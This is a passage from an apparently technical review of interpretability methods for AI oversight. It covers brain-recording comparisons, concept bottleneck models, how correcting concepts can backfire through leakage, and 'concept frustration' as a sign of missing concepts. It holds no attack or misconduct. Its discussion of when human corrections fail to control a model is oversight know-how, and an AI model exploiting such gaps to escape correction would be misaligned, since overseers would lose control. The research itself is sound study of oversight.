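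The result is still weak evidence about language models in general. Of the 146 comparisons, 134 came from a single magnetoencephalography dataset, and the strongest positive control came from a different dataset. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

L-PACT also requires a comparison to meet all four conditions to pass. Jia acknowledges that this all-or-nothing rule can turn partial evidence into a negative result, and that the controls may remove some real effects of language. The requirement to beat every control mattered more here than the all-or-nothing rule. Dropping that rule would not have changed much, because no comparison met even one of the four conditions.

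A bigger limitation is that these models mostly failed to predict the recordings at all. Only 35 of the 414 correlations were above zero, as the first row of the table shows. At least 161 of the 196 comparisons that beat the simple features must therefore have done so with a correlation of zero or less. L-PACT gives good reasons to use stricter controls, but it has not yet shown that those controls would explain away the much stronger predictions that other studies report.

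### What the recordings leave out

These tests use recordings of monkeys looking at objects, or of people watching short clips and following stories. Even if a model passed all of them, we couldn't use recordings from a monkey's visual cortex to determine whether the model has the concept of a broken promise.

Stories are more relevant, because characters in them lie, help and betray each other. But the regression predicts the brain's response to the whole story, including every word and change of scene. A betrayal might take up a few seconds of an hour-long recording, so a model with no concept of betrayal could still predict the rest well and lose very little accuracy overall.

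Some research is making more specific comparisons. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports that language models match brain regions that seem to represent a concept however a person encounters it. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) specialised language models for different mental abilities and found that they better matched the corresponding parts of the brain. It compared the expected pairing of six models and six regions with all 720 possible pairings, which is a much stronger test than a single overall score.

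A similar experiment could test a value concept. Researchers could write pairs of stories that use nearly the same words but differ in whether someone breaks a promise, then record people's brain activity as they judge what the characters did. They could train one readout on the recordings and another on the model's activations to tell the two kinds of story apart, then check whether the two readouts agree on new stories. They would also need stories that are equally emotional or surprising but involve no promise, since the brain may be responding to emotion or surprise rather than to the broken promise.

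Even if a model predicted brain recordings well, that would not show that a person could recognise the model's concept. People are not aware of most of what their brains represent. Nobody can tell by introspection which edges a neuron in V1 responds to, so a model could predict V1 perfectly using features that its users would never recognise. The same could be true of brain areas involved in moral judgment. Someone may reliably react to unfair treatment without being able to say what made it unfair, and a model that predicted the reaction would not make the reason clearer.

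For most value concepts, showing people examples and asking for their judgments is simpler than recording their brain activity. Overseers would also use those judgments to correct a model. Brain recordings could add the most where people make a distinction consistently but cannot put it into words. Researchers would then have to find another way to show people the distinction.

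## Concept bottleneck models and the intervention test

Probes, similarity scores and brain recordings measure correlation, so they can't show whether a model uses a concept when it answers. An intervention such as steering can test this, but in an ordinary network, changing the activations along one direction may also affect other concepts. A concept bottleneck model allows a cleaner test because it predicts a list of named concepts and then makes its final prediction from those. A person can therefore overwrite one concept without changing the others.

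*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares two bird classifiers, each with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed variables. Although both predicted the named concepts about equally well, correcting those concepts made one classifier much more accurate at identifying species. The other hardly changed because it relied on the unnamed variables.

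### The architecture

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and made these corrections its main purpose. A concept encoder g turns an input x, such as a photograph, into concept values ĉ. A task predictor f turns those values into an answer ŷ:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

To build one from an ordinary network, researchers resize a layer so that it has one unit per concept and train each unit to match people's labels for that concept. The model needs these labels only during training. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

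- Independent: train g to predict the concepts from the photographs, and train f separately on the correct concept labels.
- Sequential: train g first, then train f on g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- Joint: train both together to minimise (error in the answer) + λ · (error in the concepts).

With a small λ, joint training lets the concept values drift away from their labels if that improves the answers.

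A correction changes only a value in the model, so the intervention test is about what causes the model's prediction. Koh and colleagues give the example of a knee X-ray model that uses swelling to judge how severe a patient's arthritis is. Correcting the swelling value could improve the model's answer even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

### Correcting one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a black tern, but the light makes its wings look brown. The numbers here are invented.

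1. The encoder gives "black wings" a value of 0.2 and "brown wings" a value of 0.7, along with values for 110 other concepts.
2. The task predictor calculates a score for each species from a weighted sum of these values. Suppose only two species are plausible, and they differ only in wing colour. The tern's score minus the other's is 5 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.7 = −2.5, which gives the tern a probability of 8%.
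3. A person looks at the photograph and says that the wings are black. This sets "black wings" to 1 and every other wing colour to 0.
4. The task predictor recalculates. The difference is now 5, and the tern's probability is 99%.

If the answer had stayed the same, wing colour would not have decided this prediction. Researchers draw an intervention curve by repeating the procedure on many photographs and plotting accuracy against the number of concepts they corrected.

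### The original results

Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. They also used 36,369 knee X-rays, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs. The knee model graded arthritis from 0 to 3, and the table gives its typical error (root mean square) on that scale.

| Training | Wrong species | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
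| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models needed corrections to several groups of concepts before they improved substantially, partly because the researchers chose the groups at random. Independent models gained the most on both tasks, as you would expect if their task predictors had learned from correct values.

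The bird models got about 3% of concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. With 112 concepts, a 3% error rate still means three or four mistakes per photograph.

More recent studies disagree about whether a bottleneck makes bird models less accurate, largely because they compare it with different networks. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report 91.9% accuracy for an ordinary network and 77.8% for their best bottleneck model. Marcou and colleagues report 68.6% and 71.8%, respectively, on the same dataset. A bottleneck model that beats a weak ordinary network may still be less accurate than a strong one. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, both studies found a gap of less than one percentage point between ordinary and bottleneck models.

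### Which concepts to correct, and who corrects them

People are unlikely to check all 112 concepts for every photograph, so the order in which they correct them matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that halving the error on bird photographs took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about.

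Uncertainty alone can waste a person's time on concepts that don't affect the answer. Another of their methods scores each concept i by how much a correction would be expected to change the prediction:

score = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 0, ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 1, ŷ)

D measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers would move. Even a concept with a value of 0.5, the most uncertain value, scores zero if no answer depends on it. On a set of skin images, this method worked better than the others, although it beat random order by less than the best method did on bird images. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across many inputs also helped, so that hard cases got more of them.

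These experiments assume that every correction is right. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption in a test with pictures of fictional robots, whose type depended on known body features such as foot shape. It compared perfect corrections with corrections from a language model and from a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. An ordinary network was 88% accurate.

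| Concepts corrected | Perfect | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The expert helped most with a single correction, presumably because further ones replaced some correct values with wrong ones. The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but it was guessing about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the gains swapped too. A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be. Someone who usually recognises harm but misses the same cases as the model would add little.

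### Passing corrections on

In a standard bottleneck model, correcting a bird's breast colour has no effect on the value for the colour of its underparts, though the two usually match. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Marcou and colleagues build on, learn how concepts vary together. If someone corrects concept i, the expected score of concept j becomes

μⱼ + (Σᵢⱼ / Σᵢᵢ) · (zᵢ − μᵢ)

where μ is a concept's score before the correction, zᵢ is the corrected score, Σᵢᵢ is the variance of concept i and Σᵢⱼ is its covariance with concept j. Suppose "black breast" and "black underparts" have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, and both have a score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%. Raising the breast score to 3 raises the underparts score to 2, or 88%.

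Letting one correction change related concepts saves work when the usual pattern holds, but it would introduce a new error for a bird with a black breast and white underparts. On the animal dataset, the first few corrections slightly reduced the accuracy of Marcou and colleagues' concept predictions before later ones raised it again. The same could happen with moral concepts. Harm and intent often go together, so correcting "harmful" might wrongly mark an accident as deliberate.

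*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer specify which concepts can affect which. In the paper's clothing example, correcting "clothes" can change "tops", which can then change the prediction from a bag to a shirt. A person can inspect those links and object to them more easily than with a table of learned covariances.

Concept embedding models give each concept a long list of numbers instead of a single value. The model calculates one list for "present" and another for "absent" from the photograph, and a person correcting the concept selects which list the model uses. The lists can carry details that the concept's name leaves out, which helps when the named concepts are incomplete. Marcou and colleagues found that, with only 22 bird concepts, this design identified 64.8% of species, against 47.9% for a strict bottleneck.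 But the person making the correction can't see what else the list contains.

### Reading an intervention curve

A rising curve shows that the final prediction depends on the named concepts and that correct values tend to lead to correct answers. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds a useful check by inserting deliberately wrong values, which should make a model less accurate if it relies on its concepts.

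The curve is much weaker evidence about the encoder. Once someone has corrected every concept in a strict bottleneck, the photograph no longer affects the answer, so the end of the curve measures only whether the task predictor can work out the answer from the labels. In an independently trained model, the task predictor has learned from labels alone, so the curve would end at the same point even if the encoder had learned nothing.

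A steep intervention curve may simply mean that the encoder was poor. *TRACE* (2026), a bottleneck model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, gained 14 and 26 points from corrections on the two parts of its data where it started lowest. On the part where it started highest, it stopped improving after two corrections.

The bird dataset makes this problem worse. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, set by majority vote. Each species has its own combination of values, and Marcou and colleagues confirm that a simple classifier can identify every species from the labels alone. In principle, eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 species. A "correction" can therefore act as a hint about the species. Giving the same corrections to a predictor that never sees the photograph and comparing the two curves would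 help.

The labels can also contradict the photograph. Shin and colleagues point out that most black terns in the dataset have black underparts but some have white ones. A tern with white underparts is still labelled as having black ones, so a person who described the bird accurately could push the model towards the wrong species.

Most intervention curves use dataset labels like these rather than corrections from people. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that 72 used the bird dataset. The ten most common datasets cover subjects such as birds, faces, medical images and restaurant reviews, and none is about moral judgment. People seem to notice some errors, since participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) intervened more often when the model's concepts were wrong. But Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) expect people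 to correct only a few concepts at a time, and show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that this can make the model's answer worse.

### Choosing the concepts

Someone also has to choose the concepts before training, and corrections can't add a missing one. In another version of the robot test, the real rule depended on whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat, but the concept list named only the six foot shapes in the training pictures. For a robot with a new foot shape, the correct value of all six was "no". With every concept corrected, the standard bottleneck model correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar foot shapes and 77% of robots with new ones.

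Richer models did not solve this problem. Skirzyński and colleagues found that a concept embedding model had encoded the shape of the new feet, and a probe trained on those robots could read it with 99% accuracy. But the model encoded this information differently than it did for familiar feet, and its task predictor hardly used it.

Choosing concepts well can make corrections more useful. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picked concepts for their relevance to an agent's decisions in simple games. After corrections, its agents earned 87% more reward than the best alternative in one game, but only 0.5% more in another.

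Many researchers now automate the choice of concepts to avoid the cost of labelling. In label-free models, a language model proposes the concept names, and a model trained on pictures and captions scores how well each name fits an image. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to news articles with pictures, using concept names from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Its basic bottleneck model classified the articles with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% without the bottleneck. But the "true" value of each concept was a similarity score from other models, so matching it doesn't show that a person would agree. In the robot test, even perfect corrections made label-free models less accurate, because the models relied on extra information in their concept scores.

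Researchers can also add a bottleneck after training. A post-hoc bottleneck model keeps an existing network fixed and trains new concept and answer predictors on its activations. Galliamov and colleagues note that these models usually need an extra connection that bypasses the concepts to match the accuracy of other models, and corrections don't affect what passes through it. Even without that connection, the test would apply to the new predictors, not to the original network, which could still produce its own answers in some other way.

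### Language models with concept layers

The company Guide Labs built a concept layer into a language model from the start. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a model with 8 billion parameters and presents concept control as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. The model has 33,732 named concepts, but *Can You See What's Inside?*, a technical review by Classmethod, also counts 101,196 unnamed ones, so about three-quarters of the model's concepts have no label for a person to check.

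*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how to steer such a model. Each concept has its own direction, which the model uses to predict words. To strengthen a concept, the method adds that direction to the activations in several layers before the bottleneck. This is better grounded than steering with a direction that researchers estimate afterwards. But it isolates a concept less cleanly than overwriting one value in a bird model, because the added signal passes through further layers that may change other concepts too.

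An outside test of Steerling-8B was discouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the model 400 short medical cases and tried to correct its failures to spot emergencies and other hazards. In the cases that doctors wrote, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. The researchers tried setting the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard to five fixed values. Zero, which switched the concepts off, worked best, but it corrected only 17 of the misses and made the model miss 25 hazards it had previously caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones.

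The model therefore failed this intervention test, but it was a poor test of the concept layer. Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart to begin with. Guide Labs had not trained it to follow instructions. The researchers also chose the 20 concepts by their activations rather than their names, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a doctor corrected a concept they recognised.

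The same study also trained a probe on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe gave a random hazard a higher score than a random harmless case 98% of the time, yet the model's own answers flagged only 45% of hazards. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because reading the answers less strictly raised the 45% to 73%. Also, doctors wrote most of the hazard cases, while most of the harmless cases came from real patient messages, so a probe that detected only the source of a case would score about 83%.

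A simpler way to use a language model as a concept encoder is to ask it a fixed list of questions and apply a written rule to the answers to reach a decision. Developers use such systems to decide, for example, whether an AI agent may take its next action, and Skirzyński and colleagues point out that these systems are concept bottleneck models. The questions might include whether the action can be undone and whether it could hurt anyone. A person can read each answer, correct it and see whether the decision changes. But if the list doesn't include whether the people affected have agreed to the action, correcting the answers can't make the rule take their consent into account.

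## Why correcting a concept can make the prediction worse

When a concept list leaves out something the answer depends on, a trained model can encode the missing information in the values of the concepts that are on the list. Researchers call this leakage. A person who corrects one of these values erases the extra information it carried, so the final prediction can get worse even though the correction was right.

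### Two birds with red wings

Suppose a model has to tell apart two species, A and B, that both have red wings, and "has a red wing" is its only named concept. The encoder gives 0.7 to every photograph of species A and 0.9 to every photograph of species B. The task predictor outputs A if the value is below 0.8 and B if it is above. There are equal numbers of each species.

| | Species A | Species B | Accuracy |
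|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's value | 0.7 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Corrected value | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Knowing that a bird has red wings doesn't help distinguish these species, so a model that used only this concept would be right half the time. This model is always right because the concept's value, 0.7 or 0.9, identifies the species. If someone sets both values to 1, the model classifies every bird as species B.

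The person would see no warning on the screen. Both values are above 0.5, so the model would score perfectly on a standard test of whether it detects red wings. A value of 0.7 looks like mild uncertainty, and reviewers can usually save time by checking the least certain concepts first. Here, reviewers who did that would start with the photographs of species A, where confirming the red wings the model had already detected would make every correct prediction wrong.

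*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example with two concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but an encoder could give "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. The task predictor could then tell cats from dogs just by comparing the two values.

### How training produces leakage

Joint training rewards this kind of code because it minimizes the sum of the task error and λ times the concept error. Suppose both errors are the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If the encoder outputs 0.99 for both species, the concept error is only 0.01, but the task predictor has to guess between them, so the task error is 0.69. If the encoder instead outputs 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for the other, the average concept error rises to 0.23, but the task error can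 fall almost to zero. With λ equal to 1, the total falls from 0.70 to about 0.23.

A larger λ makes the leak smaller but doesn't remove it. With λ = 4, an encoder that outputs 0.7 and 0.9 no longer has a lower total loss than the encoder that doesn't leak, but one that outputs 0.98 and 0.99 does, at about 0.06 against 0.73. The task predictor needs larger weights to separate two values that are so close.

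Information can leak under sequential training too, even though the encoder learns only from concept labels. If species A's wings are a duller red, the encoder may be less confident that they are red, and the task predictor can learn to use that lower confidence to identify the species. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found that the natural ways of reducing leakage do not fully work (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021).

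The task predictor can't learn such a code if it is trained on the correct concept labels (independent training) or receives only a yes or no for each concept (a hard bottleneck). Both methods usually make the model less accurate, and Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. First, the named concepts may not capture all the information in the input about the answer. Second, the encoder usually predicts each concept separately, so it can't express that fur and scales never occur together. The task predictor can learn to allow for this from the encoder's exact values, but not from yes or no alone.

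They propose a score for the first problem:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here, I measures shared information, y is the answer, c is the true concept values, and x is the input. The score is 1 if the concepts contain all the information about the answer that the input does, and 0 if they contain none of it, as with the two red-winged birds.

### Measuring leakage

Moreau and colleagues use two measures of leakage. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept ĉᵢ carries about the answer, compared with the true concept cᵢ:

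CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. In the red-wing example, the predicted value carries one bit of information about the species, the true value carries none, and H(y) is one bit. CTL is therefore 1, which means complete leakage.

Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)))

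If the value for "harmful" also carried information about whether the person affected had agreed, correcting that value could erase the information. Moreau and colleagues studied jointly trained models that classify news articles. They found that concepts with more of one kind of leakage tended to have more of the other, and that the concepts the models detected worst leaked the most about the answer.

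Because CTL looks at one concept at a time, it can miss information spread across several. If the encoder's overall confidence varies a lot between photographs, neither "fur" nor "tail" alone reveals much about whether an animal is a cat, but comparing the two still does. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a measure that would detect this. It is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone. The red-wing model scores 100% − 50% = 50 points. However, a model that leaks and also makes other mistakes may stay below that best accuracy and score zero.

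### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the standard design. Training requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing prevents it from containing other information too. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective.

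To test this, they left some features of the input off the concept list and measured how much a model's activations revealed about those features beyond what the named concepts revealed. One dataset has synthetic pictures of an object in a room. The task was to identify the object's shape, and the named concepts were its colour and size. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about other features each model's activations removed.

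| Model | Floor and wall colour | Orientation | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Concept embedding | 15.8% | 40.9% | 100% |
| Minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 2.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0% | 0% | 30.1% |

The standard bottleneck kept information about orientation, which the task didn't require. On bird photographs, it kept as much information about the missing features as an ordinary network did (3.8% for both).

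Two designs that pass on only yes-or-no values identified the shape 29.7% of the time, so most of the standard bottleneck's 100% accuracy must have come from leakage. The minimal bottleneck with a weak penalty also reached 100%, although it kept little information about the features in the table. Information about the shape itself could leak without raising the leakage scores for those features, so low scores don't show that the answer isn't leaking.

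Almudévar and colleagues' remedy, the minimal bottleneck, adds a penalty that pulls a unit towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. The penalty would pull the unit towards the same value for both red-winged species, leaving the task predictor no difference to use. On the bird photographs, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. The researchers say such a loss is not a bad sign, because the model is relying less on information outside its named concepts.

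Correcting several concepts in standard bottleneck models sometimes increased the error. Minimal bottlenecks with a weak or medium penalty generally responded best to corrections, especially when some concepts were left uncorrected. But on a dataset of animals, where all the models kept little extra information, using minimal bottlenecks made almost no difference.

Galliamov and colleagues tried a similar penalty and found that accuracy rose steadily as they corrected more groups of concepts. Hard bottlenecks started with much lower accuracy and improved slowly over the first few corrections, so they may not suit a reviewer with little time. The groups were chosen at random, so a steady rise doesn't rule out that correcting the concepts a reviewer would choose could lower accuracy.

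### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If a list of animal features omits "scales", a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles, so the missing information has to reach the task predictor some other way.

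His main example uses 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A hybrid model, which also had 500 unnamed units, identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two detected the named concepts about equally well, and the hybrid gained more from corrections, though this depended on how he trained it. With 22 concepts, several leaky designs did not improve when he corrected their concepts. With all 112, every design improved, though some only slightly. An incomplete set of concepts therefore seems to be a large part of the problem.

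He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. A model's internal values consist of a part that a correction overwrites and a residual, R, that it leaves alone. C stands for the true concepts, X for the input and Y for the answer.

- Sufficiency: the residual contains everything the input reveals about the answer that the named concepts do not. In symbols, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- Localisation: what a concept adds to knowledge of the answer is in the part that a correction overwrites. More precisely, this part adds about as much information, given the rest of the model's values, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

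The red-wing model fails both conditions. It has no residual, and its wing value carries one bit of information about the species, although the true concept carries none. Suppose species A has a long tail and species B a short one. If the wing value were 1 for both species and a separate unnamed unit recorded tail length, the leakage would be benign. Correcting the wing value would change nothing, and the model would still be right every time.

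To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for the error in the answer when every named concept is set to its true value. A model can lower this penalty only by storing the missing information where corrections will not erase it. The penalty made previously unresponsive models improve when corrected. It also made the hybrid model use the named concepts much as an independent bottleneck does. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. The hybrid model and an independent bottleneck shared 4.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks and 2.0 when the hybrid model was trained without the penalty.

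This is a strong case if the goal is to identify birds, but a weaker one if people want to know why a model made a prediction. The unnamed units raise accuracy by about 26 percentage points, so in many cases they decide the answer, and a person reading the 22 concepts could not see why. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions even when there is no leakage. But a person can trace a hard bottleneck's answer entirely to its concepts, even when the answer is wrong. Someone checking whether a model will cause harm might accept lower accuracy to be able to do that.

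Some work takes a position in between. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts leakage about the answer if it is well controlled, but regards leakage between concepts as always undesirable. Havasi and colleagues put the missing information in a separate channel and train a small network to estimate that channel from the named concepts alone. A person can then compare the model's answer with and without the extra information. If the answers differ, something unnamed is affecting the decision, and correcting the named concepts may not be enough.

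### Why benign leakage can still cause harm

Verghese and colleagues proved that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and come as close as you like to sufficiency, and yet a correction can do unlimited damage. They define intervention harm as the change in average error when someone gives a set of concepts S their true values:

harm(S) = error after correcting S − error with no corrections

A positive number means the corrections made the model worse.

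The proof uses a small artificial model. Suppose a model scores how serious an incident was, adding 1 point if someone broke a rule and 100 if someone was injured. Each happens in half of all incidents, independently of the other. Of the two, only "broke a rule" is a named concept, and the encoder misjudges whether a rule was broken 1% of the time.

The model also has an unnamed unit that is 1 if the encoder's value for "broke a rule" differs from the true value for "someone was hurt", and 0 otherwise. The task predictor compares this unit with the encoder's value to predict whether anyone was hurt. This works even when the encoder is wrong about the rule, because the unnamed unit was calculated from the same wrong value.

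The table shows an incident in which someone broke a rule, nobody was hurt, and the encoder missed the rule-breaking.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Broke a rule" | 0 | 1 |
| Unnamed unit | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor's conclusion about injury | Nobody hurt | Someone hurt |
| Predicted score | 0 | 101 |
| True score | 1 | 1 |

The correction replaces an error of 1 point with an error of 100 points. In general, if the encoder is wrong with probability p and an injury adds b points, the correction raises the average squared error from p to b²p. In this example, it rises from 0.01 to 100.

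Localisation holds exactly, because the encoder's value and the true concept each add one bit of information. Sufficiency is off by only 0.08 bits, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the encoder improves. Increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large, however small p is. Both conditions compare amounts of information, so they can't detect that the predictor uses one value for two purposes.

The theorem has limits. Correction doesn't change the model's accuracy, since the model gives the wrong score for 1% of incidents both before and after. The harm can grow without limit only because the size of a mistake can. Espinosa Zarlenga, also an author of the later paper, had already written that benign leakage is necessary for safe corrections but does not guarantee them. The theorem also shows that the harm doesn't always come from the task predictor. Even the best possible predictor for the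 corrected values would have an average squared error of 99, because the unnamed unit still reflects the encoder's mistake.

His training penalty would discourage this model, since its error is huge once its only named concept is correct. But with many concepts, the penalty applies only when all of them are correct, and a reviewer will rarely correct them all.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

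Correcting some of a model's concepts can make its prediction worse even when correcting all of them would not. The task predictor learned from the encoder's concept values and the residual together. After a few corrections, it receives a mixture of true values, uncorrected values and an unchanged residual that may never have occurred in training. This can happen even with a complete concept list, for example if someone corrects the colour of a bird's breast but not the matching colour of its underparts.

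Verghese and colleagues propose a second training penalty for this. During training, they pick a random set of concepts to correct, then one more, and penalise the model if the extra correction makes the error larger:

penalty = max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

This penalty is kept from directly changing how the encoder predicts concepts, because the model might otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting them less accurately.

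They first tested both penalties on simulated data with five named concepts, few enough to check all 120 orders of correction. Without either penalty, 84% of orders passed through a harmful state. Corrections caused harm more often when the answer depended more on unnamed concepts. Adding the new penalty to Espinosa Zarlenga's reduced the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

They then made 80 lists of 50 bird features, trained hybrid models on each, and tested 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the average harm of correcting all 50 concepts fell from 0.0198 to −0.0019, which means complete correction helped slightly. But 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful state. The new penalty reduced this share to 51.4% and the average largest harm during partial correction from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

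The harm in these bird models was small. An increase of 0.0054 in this measure of error lowers the probability given to the right species by about 0.5% in relative terms. An order also counted as harmful if the error rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any point, so the figure of 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds. But each result is an average over all the test photographs, which can hide serious harm in a few cases. This matters because a reviewer corrects one case at a time, often an unusual one.

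The orders were also random, whereas people choose to correct concepts that look wrong or important. Before anyone relies on corrections to control a model, developers should therefore test the small sets of corrections that reviewers are likely to make, and report the worst individual changes as well as the average. If correcting a concept moves the answer in a direction the concept can't explain, the reviewer has reason to suspect leakage and should not simply accept the new answer.

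### Concept frustration

Correcting a concept is more likely to make the prediction worse when the list of concepts is incomplete, so it would help to know when concepts are missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a model uses something the list leaves out.

They illustrate the idea with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. Moving closer to one pole normally means moving away from the other, but going deep underground brings a person closer to both. These observations seem contradictory to someone who lacks the concept of depth.

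The method looks for the same pattern inside a model:

1. Train a concept bottleneck on a network's activations, and record the direction it uses to read each named concept.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the same activations to get a set of unnamed directions.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the task, and find which directions most affect its answer when it is unsure.
4. Calculate how similar the directions are, giving more weight to differences that affect the answer.
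5. For each pair of named concepts, look for an unnamed direction that contradicts their relationship.

For two directions u and v, the similarity in step 4 is

s(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv)

where F is the average of p(1 − p)·ggᵀ over the unsure cases. Here p is the classifier's probability for one of the two answers, and g is the direction in which its output changes fastest. Named concepts q₁ and q₂ are frustrated by an unnamed direction d if s(q₁, q₂) has the opposite sign to s(q₁, d) · s(q₂, d). The size of that product is the frustration score. If two named concepts have a similarity of −0.4 and each has a similarity of 0.5 with the same unnamed direction, the score is 0.25.

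Frustration can lower a bottleneck model's accuracy. For a simplified setting in which all the concepts follow bell curves and combine linearly, Parisini and colleagues prove that the best accuracy from the named concepts is

½ + (1/π) · arctan √((T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²))

T₁ is the named concepts' own contribution to the answer, and T₃ is the part of the missing concepts' contribution that can be predicted from the named ones. T₂ is positive if these two contributions push the answer the same way and negative if they conflict. T₄ is the part of the missing concepts' contribution that can't be predicted from the named ones, and σ² is the noise. Suppose T₁ is 4, T₃ is 1 and T₄ + σ² is 5. Accuracy is then about 78% if T₂ is 1, but 71% if it is −1. In simulations, this conflict, called frustration, also made bottleneck models less accurate at predicting the named concepts, while an ordinary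 classifier did about equally well whether the missing concepts conflicted with the named ones or reinforced them.

The researchers also tested the method on two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in news headlines. Headlines with more positive sentiment tend to have less negative sentiment, but emotionally intense headlines score higher on both. The frustration score for positive and negative sentiment was higher when emotional intensity was missing from the list of concepts. The second task was telling gulls from terns by the colour of their upperparts, their shape and their wing pattern. The frustration score for colour and shape was higher when wing pattern was missing. In both tasks, an ordinary similarity score, which ignores the task, was the same either way.

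This evidence is promising but limited. Both results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0488), and each came from ten overlapping splits of one dataset. The researchers also chose each missing concept because they knew it formed a frustrated triple. The experiments show that leaving out such a concept can have a detectable effect, but not that the method would find a concept nobody had thought of. The score also depends on the classifier in step 3, because with a linear classifier g would always point the same way and the method could never find frustration.

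For someone who corrects only a few concepts, a high frustration score is a warning that two of them may be related in a way the listed concepts don't account for. People would have to study examples to work out what the unnamed direction represents, then label the new concept and retrain the model, which a reviewer can't do while checking a single decision.

A low score is less informative, because the method can't detect a missing concept that is unrelated to the named ones or that reinforces their usual relationship. The red-winged birds example has only one named concept, so there is no pair to contradict. Comparing a hard bottleneck with an ordinary network would reveal the problem there, because the bottleneck would be right only half the time. That gap would suggest that a concept is missing from the list, but not that the concept is tail length.

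## Experiments on whether people can use a model's concepts

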